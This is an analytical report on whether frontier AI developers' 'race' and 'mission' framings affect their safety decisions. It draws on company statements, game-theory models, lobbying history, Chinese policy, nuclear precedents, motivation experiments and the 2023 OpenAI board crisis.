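# Race and mission: how AI developers describe their work, and whether the description changes what they do about safety

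## What developers say they are doing, and what counts as a safety priority

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available. In the West, these include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk founded as xAI. In China, DeepSeek is close to the frontier. Several of these companies aim to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary, and OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most "economically valuable work".

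AI developers describe their work to the public, their staff and governments mainly as a race that someone will win and as a mission to benefit humanity. They also decide how long to test a new model and whether to hold it back. People who study the industry disagree about whether the descriptions influence those decisions and, if so, in which direction.

### Race, mission and mixtures of the two

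The *race frame* describes AI development as a contest in which coming first is what counts. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, quotes Musk's blunt version: "If your competitor is racing toward AI and you don't, they will crush you." Six years later he launched xAI and said it was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (Fortune, 2023).

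The *mission frame* describes AI development as service to a purpose beyond the company, such as benefit to humanity. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), set out how the company means to make decisions, starting from its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI reached that wording after several revisions in its tax filings, which Willison (2026) collected in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*. Google DeepMind uses similar language even in *Finding humour in AI*, a page about one employee's creative work, where it gives its mission as building AI responsibly "to benefit humanity".

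Few companies describe their work only as a race or only as a mission. Musk, in the same 2023 conversation, said xAI's overarching purpose was to try to understand the universe. OpenAI uses both descriptions in its Charter. It says it is concerned that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and promises in the *stop-and-assist clause* that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The next passage says that OpenAI must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. By that reasoning, the mission requires the company to keep pace with the leaders.

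Anthropic combines the race and mission frames in another way, by presenting safety as something companies can compete on. One of the values in its *Making AI systems you can rely on* is to start a *race to the top*, in which one company's safety practices push competitors to match them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also uses "race" in its ordinary sense. In a statement on American leadership in AI, he wrote that the company had supported President Trump's efforts to expand energy provision "in order to win the AI race".

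Meta's emphasis changed with the audience. In an internal memo that Fortune (2025) obtained, Mark Zuckerberg committed to "doing what it takes for Meta to lead the way" and mentioned a vision of superintelligence for everyone. A month later, his public letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, focused on that vision and left out the goal of leading.

People also use the race frame for different purposes. Policy researchers in Washington searched more than 4,000 English-language articles, published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, for metaphors of competition such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". They sorted the uses by purpose: to explain the state of the world, to motivate a change, or to criticise the metaphor. Most uses were explanatory, though the other two became more common. People from the technology sector, senators and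 defence officials were prominent among the Americans who used the metaphors to motivate. The number of articles with a competition metaphor grew over the period, but their share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015. These findings are provisional, cover only the press, and predate the current generation of AI products. By the same sorting, Musk was explaining in 2017 why companies hurry, while Zuckerberg was using his memo to motivate a workforce, so it is more plausible that race talk changed behaviour in Zuckerberg's case.

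On the pages where they introduce themselves, AI companies mostly describe their work as a mission. Google DeepMind writes about improving billions of lives. Even SpaceXAI and DeepSeek, which say the least about benefit to humanity, write about discovery and distant aims, SpaceXAI in *Understand the Universe* and DeepSeek (2026) in its V4 launch note.

| Developer | How it describes its purpose | How it describes its rivals | Source and date |
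|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | Names none; warns of power in the hands of "a small handful of companies" and expects to work with "other AGI efforts" | Altman, 26 April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity" | Names none; wants to set the industry's bar for safety and "drive others to do the same" | Anthropic, undated page as it stood on 24 June 2026 |
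| Google DeepMind | To build the next generation of AI "safely and responsibly" | Names none; calls the two teams that formed it "leading AI labs" | Google DeepMind, undated page |
| Meta | To "bring personal superintelligence to everyone" | "Others in the industry", unnamed, who would automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity living on a dole | Meta, 30 July 2025 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | To build AI tools that help researchers solve complex problems | Names none; calls itself "a leading company" and advertises the size of its computing cluster | SpaceXAI, undated page as it stood on 2 September 2026 |
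| DeepSeek (China) | To advance steadily towards its "ultimate goal of AGI" | Mentions none in its closing statement of purpose | DeepSeek, 24 April 2026 |

None of the six developers names a competitor in its statement of purpose. Meta comes closest, contrasting its philosophy with one it attributes to others. Someone who read only these pages would conclude that the industry hardly thinks about rivals, so a fair reading of a company's words has to also include memos, interviews and lobbying.

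DeepSeek is hard to classify under these definitions. On its profile at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, it calls itself a company "dedicated to making AGI a reality" and speaks of unravelling a mystery with curiosity. That is a purpose beyond profit, but it has no stated beneficiary and no reference to safety. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that long-term AGI development comes before maximising profit. The remark comes from a transcript that DeepSeek has not officially confirmed, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research*.

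### The words, the competition and the decisions

Arguments about AI races often conflate what a company says, how much pressure it faces from rivals, and what it decides about safety. Each can change without the others changing. DeepSeek's mission statement doesn't mention competitors, yet its engineers compare themselves closely with them. In the technical paper for V4, they put their model about three to six months behind the best, the Council on Foreign Relations reported. In *Built for broad benefit*, a plan written almost entirely in the language of mission, Altman and Pachocki (2026) concede that the incentives around commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". If they are right, rewriting the plan in different terms would not change those incentives.

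The distinction matters most when someone tries to infer a cause. Suppose a developer starts to speak of a race and, in the same quarter, cuts its testing of new models from eight weeks to three. The talk may have made its staff less patient with caution. A rival's launch may have prompted both the talk and the cut. Or the talk may have alarmed the rival, which sped up and so gave the first developer a real reason to hurry. These three explanations look alike from outside. Telling them apart requires a situation in which the wording changes while the rewards stay the same. A change in behaviour caused only by what a situation is called is a *label effect*, and psychologists and economists can look for one in the laboratory more easily than anyone can inside a company.

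### Signs of a safety priority

This report defines a developer's *safety priorities* as what it gives up for safety, because a company can publish a principle without giving up anything. Outsiders can look for evidence of four kinds of sacrifice.

Testing time is the simplest sign: the number of weeks between when a model is ready to test and when customers get it. It is also the sign most exposed to competition, because each week of delay puts a developer at a disadvantage when a rival is about to launch. It can be misleading, since a developer that tests early versions during training may need less time at the end, and employees often use a model long before the public does. It is therefore safer to compare two releases by the same company than releases by different companies.

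The share of staff and computing power that a developer devotes to safety shows its priorities better than the total does. A safety team can double in size and still become a smaller part of the company if the rest triples. Computing power is the more telling measure, because safety researchers need chips that their colleagues want for training the next model. Both measures are hard to compare across companies, because work that makes a model follow instructions reliably is classified as safety research at one company and product development at another.

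A company that writes down conditions for delay commits itself before it comes under pressure. Companies usually publish these conditions in a *safety framework*, a policy that sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards or delays. Anthropic published the first version of its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. How much a condition constrains a company depends on what triggers it, who judges whether it has been met, and what releases the company from it. One such release is a *competitor clause*, which lets a developer relax or drop a safeguard because of what rivals do. Under the stop-and-assist clause in OpenAI's Charter, by contrast, a rival's progress triggers restraint. But the Charter gives only a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years, and leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements. Altman's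 2026 principles are looser still. He expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", but he gives no threshold. Until a condition backs it, this forecast of restraint counts as a statement about safety, not a commitment.

The last question is who can stop a release. Anthropic calls its mission "the final arbiter in our decisions", but someone has to interpret it, and the final say rests with a board elected by stockholders and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust. At Google DeepMind, an internal Responsibility and Safety Council co-chaired by the chief operating officer evaluates research and projects, according to the company's *Responsibility & Safety*. Evaluating a project is a weaker power than halting it, and executives who answer for a company's growth are not well placed to halt one.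 Fortune (2026) put the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the restructured company at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, but nobody could tell from these figures who may hold back a model. Altman and Pachocki favour an international organisation that would make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary, which would place some of this power outside any single company. A veto that someone has already used at a commercial cost is better evidence of who can stop a release than an organisation chart.

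### Two games

The kind of competition developers are in partly determines whether how they describe their work could change any of these signs. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, offers two simple models. In each, developers A and B choose at the same time between being careful and being fast. The numbers are illustrative scores, with A's first, and higher is better.

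In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by defecting no matter what the other does, though both would be better off if they both cooperated. In a race between AI developers, defecting means moving fast.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A is fast | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A scores 5 by being fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A scores 1 by being fast and 0 by being careful. A should therefore be fast in either case, and the same reasoning applies to B. They score 1 each, though they would have scored 3 each if both had been careful.

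In an *assurance game*, cooperating is each side's best choice if it is confident enough that the other will cooperate.

| Assurance game | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A is fast | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best by matching B. If B is careful, A gets 4 for being careful and 3 for being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 for being careful and 2 for being fast. The outcomes where both are careful and where both are fast are stable, and A will choose care if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to be careful.

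In the assurance game, each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so talk of a race or a common purpose could matter by shifting that expectation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer's best choice is the same whatever it expects the other to do, so talk that doesn't change the payoffs gives neither developer a reason to be careful.

People disagree about which game describes the AI industry. Musk's warning about being crushed fits both, because it corresponds to the 0 for the lone careful developer, which is the same in each. The games differ in the score for the lone fast developer, which is higher than the score for mutual care in the first game and lower in the second. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn that racing ahead at the expense of safety makes sense only for someone who expects a disproportionate share of the benefits, which describes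 the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's claim that the market agrees with its emphasis on safety points toward the second game, because the reward for being fast alone shrinks if customers punish a reckless product.

The scores developers give to each outcome can also change. Researchers who model AI races use the term *enmity* for how much worse a team considers a rival's win than its own. If a developer comes to see its rival as a menace, it will give an even lower score to the worst outcome, in which it takes care and the rival races past. It will then want firmer assurance that the rival will take care too before it slows down. Race talk that breeds enmity would therefore change these scores as well as developers' guesses about each other.

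Five views of what the descriptions do to safety priorities follow from different answers to these questions:

- Race talk weakens safety, because people who believe they are in a contest come to see caution as lost ground.
- A mission protects safety, because it gives staff and directors a reason to refuse a risky release.
- A mission excuses haste, because people who are sure they serve humanity can justify almost any shortcut.
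- Staying ahead serves safety, because only a developer at the front can shape what the others do.
- Incentives decide and words follow, because companies respond to money and rivals and then pick the language that suits.

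## The view that race talk weakens safety

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at the University of Cambridge, gave an early and careful statement of this view in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). The paper shared the best-paper award at that year's AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh began by observing that people increasingly described AI development as a race for strategic advantage, sometimes when discussing weapons but often more broadly. They wrote that this talk reflected real changes in strategy, because companies' research groups were competing for a limited pool of talented researchers and states such as China were announcing that they meant to lead the world in AI.

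They then treated both the story of a race and an actual race as sources of danger, including incentives to cut corners on safety and governance and a higher risk of conflict. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, a review of ethics guidelines, drew on their paper to explain how the story could create these dangers. People who think they are in a race start to regard ethical considerations as "impediments" and drop them from research and development. He judged that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes technical precautions less likely and discourages dialogue between research groups.

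The two possible sources of harm need different remedies. If the harm comes from competition, changing the vocabulary will not help, and developers need rules or agreements that also bind their rivals. People can reduce any harm that comes from the story by talking differently. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore ended by asking what researchers could do, and how people might describe the rush to build powerful AI in ways that encourage collaboration and responsible progress.

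Later writers have proposed replacements for race talk, and they disagree about how much of the competition to keep. Hagendorff wants people to stop thinking in terms of in-groups and out-groups, so that the race becomes global cooperation. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) keep the idea of American leadership but redefine the leader as the country with the most useful, reliable and safe AI. Like Anthropic's race to the top, their version keeps the rivalry but changes what the rivals compete over.

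### How the story could make itself true

The most serious charge against race talk is that it can start a race that would not otherwise have happened. A developer hears that its rivals are racing and expects to lose ground if it is careful, so it speeds up. Its rivals see this, conclude that the talk of a race was true, and speed up too.

The assurance game from the previous section shows that this can happen even if the rewards stay the same. In that game, developer A should be careful only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. The table applies the same scores to three levels of A's confidence that B will be careful.

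| Chance A gives to B being careful | A's average score for being careful | A's average score for being fast | A's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 | 2.8 | Careful |
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.6 | Fast |
| 20% | 0.8 | 2.2 | Fast |

Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that B will be careful, then reads that B is racing. If A's estimate falls to 60%, A will choose speed, even if the report was false. B sees this and lowers its own estimate that A will be careful. Both then choose speed and score 2 each, when they could have scored 4 each. Correcting the false report won't make them careful again, because by then each has seen the other hurry.

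Several writers have described the same loop between countries. A 2019 essay on military AI in Foreign Affairs argued that the real danger was the perception of a race, which would prompt everyone to rush out unsafe systems. CSET's *Mainframes*, which counted competition metaphors in the press, said that perceptions of an arms race could lead great powers to neglect investment in safety and security. Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true through the actions it inspires, and link it to the *security dilemma*, in which one state's defensive measures look to another like preparations for attack. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy, called the arms-race framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy that fosters nationalism". She now directs a Cambridge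 project whose first essay collection, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), challenges that framing.

The fullest account of how the loop might run between the United States and China comes from a San Francisco writer, Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*. She points out that American companies aim their warnings at officials in Washington, but officials in Beijing can read them too. If Chinese leaders accept that whoever falls behind in AI will be permanently subjugated, they have reason either to catch up or to try to stop the technology altogether, for example by disrupting the production of advanced chips. She cites China's export restrictions on gallium and germanium, two materials used in chipmaking, and a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund announced in May 2024.

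Those examples are weaker evidence for the effect of race talk than they seem. China was responding to American controls on chip exports, which would have hurt its industry however anyone described them. The fund was also the third of its kind in a decade, so China's drive to make its own chips began before the controls. Werner shows that the two governments provoke each other, but it is harder to tell from her examples how much the race talk contributed.

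The loop also depends on listeners who can't see for themselves what their rivals are doing. Companies in the same city that hire from the same pool of engineers learn a lot about each other from each new model, and a speech about racing tells them little more. The loop is more plausible between countries, where each side has to guess at the other's plans. It is also plausible inside a company, because staff who hear their chief executive promise to do whatever it takes to lead may have less patience with a colleague who wants another month of testing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, like Hagendorff, reasoned about such effects but did not measure them in any company's testing time or staffing.

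### Race talk in lobbying

Race talk can also affect safety decisions by influencing legislation. If a law made every developer test its models before release, a careful company would no longer lose weeks to a careless one. The law would change developers' incentives as well as their expectations of each other, so it could help even if the industry is in a prisoner's dilemma. If lobbyists use race talk to defeat such a law, caution remains a competitive disadvantage for every company, including those whose staff never believed in the race.

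Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this lobbying from 2017 to 2026. It draws largely on *When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished paper dated April 2026 that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. Transformer discloses that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that focuses on global catastrophic risks. Readers may suspect such a funder of favouring regulation, but it counts in favour of the article's candour that it also reports the foundation's funding of CSET and RAND, two of the research organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's belief in a race.

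In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, which Transformer describes as the first American proposal to require companies to safety-test powerful models before releasing them. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main stated objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, so the veto does not show that the China argument was decisive.

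OpenAI used the same argument for different ends in 2025, when the Trump administration asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI's submission mentions China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, according to Transformer. The company cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, increase the government's use of AI, and loosen copyright limits on training data. It said it hoped American-led AI would "prevail over CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). The submission does not contradict the stop-and-assist clause in OpenAI's Charter, which covers only value-aligned, safety-conscious projects, but its tone is far from the Charter's.

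Altman had made a similar pitch before OpenAI published its Charter. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, he warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes an August 2026 letter in which Zuckerberg still stressed actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

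Officials have taken up the argument. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" without imposing European-style rules on developers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further when he ordered the military to adopt AI, saying that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", in which AI systems pursue goals people did not intend. His remark is the clearest case in this literature of an official choosing speed over safety because of a race, but it concerned the armed forces, not the testing companies do before releasing a product.

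*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that race rhetoric leads to a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments weaken their rules at home and reduce international agreements to toothless statements of principle. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* finds the same rhetoric in campaigns about competition law, data privacy and state support for the industry. Companies would want to win those arguments even if AI posed no safety risk, which suggests that lobbyists often use the race story on many issues, not only safety.

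It is less clear how often race talk succeeds in weakening regulation. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which had imposed basic safety reporting requirements, the same day DeepSeek released its R1 model. His AI adviser David Sacks then said that R1 proved Trump right, using a rival's progress to justify a decision already made. In 2025, lobbyists promoted a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, and advertisements warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand". The Senate removed the moratorium from its bill by 99 votes to 1.

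Race talk has also supported opposite policies, because the word "race" leaves its users a good deal of room to decide what winning requires. Anthropic's Amodei wants to win by denying China advanced chips, while Nvidia, which sells them, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Rendall and colleagues observe that the US government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which fits poorly with a belief that the country is in an all-out race.

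### Is China racing?

If China is not racing, the case against safety rules loses its main premise. Ó hÉigeartaigh now argues that the race with China began as a fiction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length from his *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, where he reasons that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that people promote the stronger versions of the race story almost exclusively in the West. He writes that the real race to AGI is between companies based mainly in the United States. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not appear to be racing towards superintelligence, at least in public. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

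Chinese policy documents mostly support critics who doubt that China is racing to build AGI. In 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, which alarmed American technology and defence circles. But the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of China's current strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also not made a concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for any serious state project to build AGI at scale.

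The investment figures are more ambiguous. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer that says it is pursuing AGI, raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. But investment depends on resources as well as ambition, and a company with fewer chips and poorer investors may want AGI just as much. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites an announcement by Bank of China, which the state controls, of a 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) investment in AI. Money for AI in general may go to factory robots as easily as to AGI, so the sum does not show what China is aiming for.

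Chinese developers nevertheless compete close to the frontier. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and DeepSeek followed with R1 four months later. DeepSeek's founder reportedly puts AGI ahead of profit, and the chief executives of Zhipu and Alibaba have also said they want to build it. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, apparently to train their own. The numbers are specific, but Anthropic has an interest in publicising them because it competes with all three companies and favours tighter export controls.

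The public evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that the Chinese state is racing to build AGI in order to dominate the world. It gives much better support to the claim that Chinese companies are trying to match the best American models. Lobbyists usually need the first claim, because only a contest for dominance could justify giving up safety rules altogether. But the second is enough to put pressure on a developer deciding whether to test a model for another month, since a strong and cheap rival can take its customers whatever the Chinese government intends.

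Arbel and Tokson also point to how quickly DeepSeek responded. OpenAI kept its methods quiet, but the release of o1 showed competitors that the approach worked, and they shifted their efforts towards it. If a lead lasts only months and each advance helps the followers, then coming first and the time saved by skipping a test are both worth less than the race story implies. Arbel and Tokson concede that AI systems able to improve themselves might turn a short lead into a lasting one, though they doubt that the gains would compound fast enough. People who expect self-improvement to make a lead last would still have a reason to hurry, whatever Chinese policy documents show.

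The sources for the "fiction" thesis are also not fully independent of one another. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the 2018 paper with Cave, co-wrote the study behind Transformer's article and is the main authority the others quote. He may still be right, and anyone can read the Chinese documents, but his critics have only one line of research to answer.

### Two precedents from the nuclear age

People who talk about an AI race often cite nuclear history. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Two episodes from nuclear history bear on whether a mistaken belief about a rival can drive an arms build-up, and whether the build-up stops once the mistake is discovered.

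In the late 1950s, American politicians and journalists warned of a *missile gap*, a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief by boasting about his missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped persuade American intelligence analysts that the Soviet Union had only a few launchers and that the United States was ahead. Kennedy's government kept building and settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union expanded its force through the 1960s and overtook the American total around the end of the decade.

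The episode fits the loop, because a false report was followed by a real build-up on both sides. But American officials kept building after they knew the truth, so the false belief cannot explain everything they did. Soviet leaders had other reasons to build, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis.

The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In late 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. The work continued, and the United States used two bombs against Japan in August 1945. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the project when he learned that Germany had given up, later recalled that some colleagues stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would shorten the war with Japan, and some because they feared for their careers.

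Rotblat's account gives reason to doubt that better information about China would slow American developers. The supposed race started the project, but by the time the race proved imaginary, the people involved had found other reasons to continue. AI companies already have other reasons, such as revenue and scientific ambition.

### Naming a race in order to end it

Some races are real, and people who want to end one have to be able to talk about it. If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, a company that is careful alone loses out, and the way out is a rule or agreement that covers them all. Nobody will negotiate one without first admitting that the problem exists. OpenAI had to acknowledge the danger of a race in its Charter before it could promise to stop competing in one. Rendall and colleagues use the word throughout a paper whose purpose is to prevent the race.

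The Cold War offers some evidence that rivals can acknowledge a race and still cooperate on safety. Neither superpower pretended there was no arms race, yet the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about *permissive action links*, devices that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. It did so because it too would suffer if the Soviet Union lost control of a warhead. Rendall and colleagues think governments could share solutions to AI alignment for the same reason. In spring 2026, the American and Chinese governments were considering official discussions about AI despite the talk of a race, according to the Wall Street Journal.

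Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh can accept much of this reply, since they named a race themselves and said that part of it was real. The purpose of the talk is still in dispute. A developer that says "we are in a race and must win" gives its rivals a reason to expect speed, while one that says "we are in a race and would slow down if you did" gives them a reason to expect care. In the assurance game, the second statement could move a rival from 60% confidence back to 80%, but only if the rival believes it, and past lobbying makes that harder. A government that has heard the race used as a sales pitch, or a competitor that has seen it used against a testing law, may take an offer to slow down as another attempt to gain an advantage.

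## The view that a mission protects safety

A company that wants only to beat its rivals has little reason to hold back a profitable model. People who believe missions protect safety think a stated mission provides that reason. If a developer has promised to benefit humanity, an engineer can object to a release that breaks the promise, a director can vote against it, and an official or reporter can ask why it went ahead. Their success depends on who joins the company, what legal powers the people responsible for the mission have, and how precisely the promise is worded.

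### Who a mission attracts

The best-known economic model of mission-driven work is in *Competition and incentives with motivated agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005). In the model, an employer hires a worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker's effort raises the chance of success, but the employer cannot observe it and so pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for success. Some workers also value success itself because they believe in the project's purpose.

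In the model, a worker's effort equals the bonus plus the value the worker places on success. Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the employer and the worker has no better offer elsewhere. For a worker who cares only about money, the employer's most profitable bonus is 0.3, which gives the project a 30% chance of success. For a worker who values success at 0.2, the most profitable bonus falls to 0.2, but the worker's effort rises, which raises the chance of success to 40%.

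This result changes when workers have better offers elsewhere, because the employer then has to raise the bonus until the job is as attractive as the alternative. A committed worker will still accept a smaller bonus than an indifferent one, but both work equally hard. AI companies recruit in such a market, so a mission may let them pay less without making their staff more diligent.

The effect of a mission is hard to measure inside real companies because people choose where they work. Carpenter and Gong (2016), in *Motivating Agents*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning students at their college to work for Barack Obama or Mitt Romney during the 2012 American presidential election. They first surveyed students' political views, and about two weeks later began inviting them to stuff and address campaign letters for 15 minutes. Some of the 207 participants received a flat $20, and others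 received an extra 50 cents or a dollar per letter.

Their 2013 working paper reports that participants working for the candidate they preferred completed 15.63 letters on average, 72% more than the 9.07 completed by those working for the opponent. Much of the gap came from the low output of the mismatched workers, who produced 43% less than participants with no strong preference. Matched workers produced roughly a quarter more than that same group. At least a quarter of the mismatched workers completed no letters, compared with only one matched worker.

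Those refusals are the closest thing in the experiment to an engineer who objects when a company abandons its purpose. But money overcame many of them. Paying a dollar per letter raised the output of mismatched workers from 6.33 letters to 11.75, which recovered more than two-thirds of the output lost to the poor match. It raised the output of matched workers by only 13%. Company shares worth millions might likewise quiet many engineers' objections.

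Other experiments have found weaker effects. *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives* reports that a prosocial mission let employers pay less, but that matching workers to their preferred missions brought no further gain. In *What drives motivated agents*, workers cared mostly about whether the employer shared their mission. If that holds in companies, staff will give less weight to a mission statement when they think their leaders don't believe it. All these experiments measured effort, not whether people would resist a dangerous order.

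Anthropic is the most prominent case of recruitment by mission in AI. Its seven co-founders left OpenAI to start a company that would pursue their vision of AI safety, and they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). Few people give up that much, though the founders will still be very rich. Leaving a company is a strong way to object to it but does little to change it, and their departure also took safety-minded people out of OpenAI and gave it a new competitor.

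### What the law can compel

An employer could recruit people for one mission and then quietly pursue another. Besley and Ghatak call this *mission drift* and suggest that a board of trustees could guard against it. AI companies have used three legal forms to make someone responsible for preventing it.

| Legal form | What it requires | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit parent | Directors must advance the charity's mission, and there are no stockholders to satisfy | The parent's board, which appoints and removes the directors of the business it controls, and the state attorney general |
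| Public benefit corporation | Directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit | Stockholders with a large enough holding |
| Trust with special shares | Trustees elect some of the directors, who then run the company under the usual rules | The trustees, within the terms of the trust agreement |

A *public benefit corporation* is the weakest of these by itself. Its directors may put safety before profit without breaking their duty, but the law requires them only to balance the two, and the public has no right to sue if they do it badly. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this form alone does not make directors accountable to anyone besides stockholders, which is why the company added a trust.

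A non-profit parent has more power, because it can replace the people who run the business. OpenAI had this structure in November 2023.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On paper, OpenAI's non-profit board was well placed to put the mission first. It controlled the company that employed OpenAI's staff and sold its products. Half of the six directors were outsiders, and Altman held no direct stake in OpenAI. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no board seat. OpenAI had also told investors in writing to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

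On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed the chairman, Greg Brockman, from the board. The four were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave almost no detail.

Brockman resigned the same day. By 20 November, Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman jobs at a new AI laboratory and indicated that their colleagues could join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept his seat.

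The directors could legally dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for his replacement. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to much of its technology, so the staff could have continued nearly the same work there. They also had money at stake, because Altman's dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

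OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the board, and their letter accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". People who had joined OpenAI to build AGI for humanity could believe that following Altman to Microsoft was the way to do it. Their response counts against the view that a mission-driven workforce will defend a cautious board.

One explanation is that the board never told the staff that safety was at stake. Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim chief executive, said the directors had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that a review by the law firm WilmerHale had attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner, however, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information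 about the company's safety processes and that directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched.

The episode is therefore strong evidence about how much a board can do with its legal powers when staff and a major partner oppose it, but weaker evidence about whether employees would support a board that openly blocked a dangerous model. No board of a frontier developer has publicly presented its staff with such a decision.

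### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, opened a review in October 2024 and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of charities, and OpenAI's beneficiary is "all of humanity". After the two offices intervened, OpenAI agreed that the non-profit would keep control and that the business would become a public benefit corporation with the same mission.

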